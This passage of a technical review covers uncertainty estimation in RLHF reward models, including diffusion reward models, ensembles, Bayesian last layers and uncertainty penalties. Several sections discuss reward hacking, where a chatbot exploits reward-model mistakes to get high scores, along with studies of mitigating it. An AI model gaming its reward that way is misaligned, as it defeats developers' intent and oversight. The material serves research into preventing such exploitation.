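Wang, He and colleagues built a diffusion reward model, which can represent a reward distribution of any shape. The model turns random noise into a reward in small steps, and repeating this many times gives the distribution. The researchers trained one version on 569,000 answers with explicit scores on up to 19 qualities. They trained a second version on comparisons, which contain no rewards, so they assigned 0.5 to the winner and -0.5 to the loser.

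Those targets largely decide the spread in advance. If an answer wins a share $p$ of its comparisons, its targets are +0.5 with probability $p$ and −0.5 otherwise, with a variance of $p(1-p)$. On the sky question, that is 0.07 for A and 0.24 for B. Answer B would have two clear peaks although a single judge gave all the verdicts. (The researchers add a Bradley-Terry term to the loss, which would shift the peaks somewhat.)

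Wang, He and colleagues report that their model's distributions have more separate peaks on answers where repeated human ratings differ more. If the model is trained on comparisons, some of this correlation could arise because that training links close votes to wide distributions. The version trained on explicit scores doesn't have this link, so the same correlation there would be better evidence that the peaks represent groups of raters with different views.

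### Uncertainty from too little data

All these spreads should remain however much data a developer collects, whereas epistemic uncertainty should shrink. The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is with an ensemble, a set of separately trained reward models like the one Christiano and colleagues used.

Ensembles are also affected by the fact that comparisons don't fix the absolute level of scores. Suppose one member gives A and B scores of 2.2 and 0, and another gives them 12.2 and 10. The gap is 2.2 in both cases, but the standard deviation of A's score across the two members is 7.1. One remedy, which *RewardUQ* describes as crucial and often overlooked, is to add a term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero. Both members then give 1.1 and −1.1, and the false uncertainty disappears. An even simpler remedy is to compute the gap within each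 member first and then measure the spread of the gaps.

A Bayesian last layer is a cheaper method. It leaves the language model as it is and puts a probability distribution on the weights $w$ that turn its features $z$ into a score $w^{\top}z$. *RewardUQ* uses a standard approximation in which the uncertainty about the weights is the inverse of

$$H = \sum (z_{\text{chosen}}-z_{\text{rejected}})(z_{\text{chosen}}-z_{\text{rejected}})^{\top} + \lambda I,$$

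where the sum runs over the training comparisons and λ represents the prior. A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic, is the same for both answers and drops out of every difference. Its weight therefore stays as uncertain as it was before training. Take λ = 1 and two features, a topic that A and B share and a level of detail that only A has. After 399 comparisons between detailed and undetailed answers, the standard deviation of each score is still about 1, while that of the gap is 0.05.

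Neither method requires assuming that the errors in two answers' scores are independent. Each ensemble member, or each draw of the weights, scores both answers, so any error the two scores share cancels when one is subtracted from the other. But *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident only if the separate bounds for the two answers don't overlap, so in this example it would never count a prediction about A and B as confident.

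*RewardUQ* compared four methods: ensembles of small networks on top of a fixed language model, ensembles that adjust the language model itself, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network, and a Bayesian last layer. The researchers trained them on three preference datasets, starting from models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on RewardBench. They scored each method by how often it was confident when right, with a deduction for being confident when wrong.

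The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but did worse than the ensemble of small networks when trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Both methods rely on fixed features, and they improved considerably when those features came from a model already trained as a reward model on 26 million comparisons. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

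All four methods were similarly well calibrated in the two model sizes that the researchers examined closely. Their stated probabilities missed the observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average, and their bounds missed by less than 0.01. The figure for the bounds counts only bounds that are too tight, so a range of 0 to 1 for every pair would get a perfect score. RewardBench has a single correct answer for each pair, so a calibrated 0.8 means that the reward model is right about 80% of such pairs, not that 80% of people prefer the answer.

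*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) models both kinds of uncertainty. It puts one distribution on the last layer's weights, which all answers share, and another on the features of each answer. The shared weights allow the errors of two answers to be correlated, as they should be. The features vary independently, so the part of the spread that represents human ambiguity relies on the same independence assumption as distributional preference learning. The scores have no absolute level, even though they can't fall below zero, because no annotator has tied zero to any standard of quality.

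Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, say that their method captures epistemic uncertainty too, but its mathematics puts it with the models of spread between judges. Each answer has a normal distribution of rewards, and the win probability is

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \int \sigma(z)\;\mathcal{N}\big(z;\ \mu_a-\mu_b,\ \sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2\big)\,dz.$$

Wider distributions only flatten the logistic curve, so a win probability of 0.90 can come from means 2.2 apart with no spread or from means 4.4 apart with variances that sum to 9. The individual variances again depend on treating the two answers as independent, and the formula does not make them shrink as data accumulate.

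The researchers measure uncertainty by how much an answer's distribution overlaps with those of other answers, on average. As they reversed more of the training labels, the overlap grew until half the labels were wrong, then fell as the model became sure of the opposite preferences. In another test, the overlap was 48 to 110% higher on mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary English chat. Both results are what one would hope for, but they could occur even if every σ stayed the same, because the overlap also grows when the means move closer together. The means would do that with half the labels reversed, or on text where the model can't tell answers apart.

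### Penalising uncertain rewards

The main use for these spreads is to prevent reward hacking, the tendency of a chatbot during RLHF to find answers that score highly because of the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model is more uncertain about such answers, penalizing uncertainty should steer the chatbot away from them.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how large the penalty should be. They imagine an opponent who may replace the believed distribution of rewards with a worse one, but pays for every departure from it. The reward that survives this treatment is

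$$\tilde r = -\beta\,\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

which for a normal distribution equals $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. For simplicity, they use the same β as in the penalty on drifting from the starting chatbot. When β is very large the formula gives the average of an ensemble's scores, and when β is close to zero it gives the lowest score. Developers had used both rules before, as well as the average minus a multiple of the variance.

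The table applies the formula to an ensemble in which eight members score an answer at 4 and two score it at 0.

| β | Exact formula | Average minus σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.06 | 3.06 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −11.0 |

When β is small, the shortcut based on the normal curve gives a reward far below any member's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, which have too few members to show the shape of the distribution. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

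The paper derives a penalty for uncertainty by guarding against the worst of the possible rewards. Averaging over those rewards instead gives $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$ for a normal distribution, which is a bonus of the same size. The first derivation therefore doesn't prove that developers ought to penalise uncertainty, and the case for the penalty depends on the practical worry about exploitation.

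The missing level matters less here than in *RewardUQ*'s test of confidence. If all answers to a prompt share the same uncertainty, the penalty lowers all their rewards equally and the chatbot's behaviour doesn't change. The kind of spread the developer penalises matters much more. In the original Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant raises average utility by 1.2, but at β = 2 the exact formula gives −0.56, which is worse than leaving the grant out. There is no shortage of data in that example, so the penalty is counting a benefit to a minority as a risk.

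Some evidence suggests that learned variances help in practice, whatever their theoretical justification. Siththaranjan and colleagues used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmfully and checked how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one. A standard model trained on the mixed data did so for 25% of the prompts, and the categorical distributional model did so for 32%. When they scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the mean, the categorical model's rate fell to 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%, two points below the standard model's. The rate for the version that used normal distributions fell from 31% to 20%. These rates could fall only if the models had given the harmful answers wider spreads than the safe ones, so the spreads reflected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

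Sun, Cheng and colleagues tested their penalty in full RLHF training. They trained the reward model on half of their preference data and a second reward model on the other half to stand in for true quality. With an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the second model's scores began to fall after about 1,500 steps. With the penalty, the scores rose until about 3,000 steps and reached a higher peak. An ensemble of five Bradley-Terry models did only slightly better than a single one.

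The stand-in came from the same datasets, so it would miss any exploit that works on both halves, such as one that relies on a preference for long answers shared by all the annotators. It's also unclear how much the variances contributed. The penalty depends on overlap with other answers, which is greatest for answers with typical scores. Two distributions with a standard deviation of 1 overlap completely if their means are equal, but if the means are 4 apart, their overlap is only 0.14 on the researchers' measure. An exploit with an unusually high score would therefore get a small penalty unless its σ was also large. Shuffling the learned variances among the answers, as Kaufmann and colleagues did with response times, would show whether the variances delayed the hacking.
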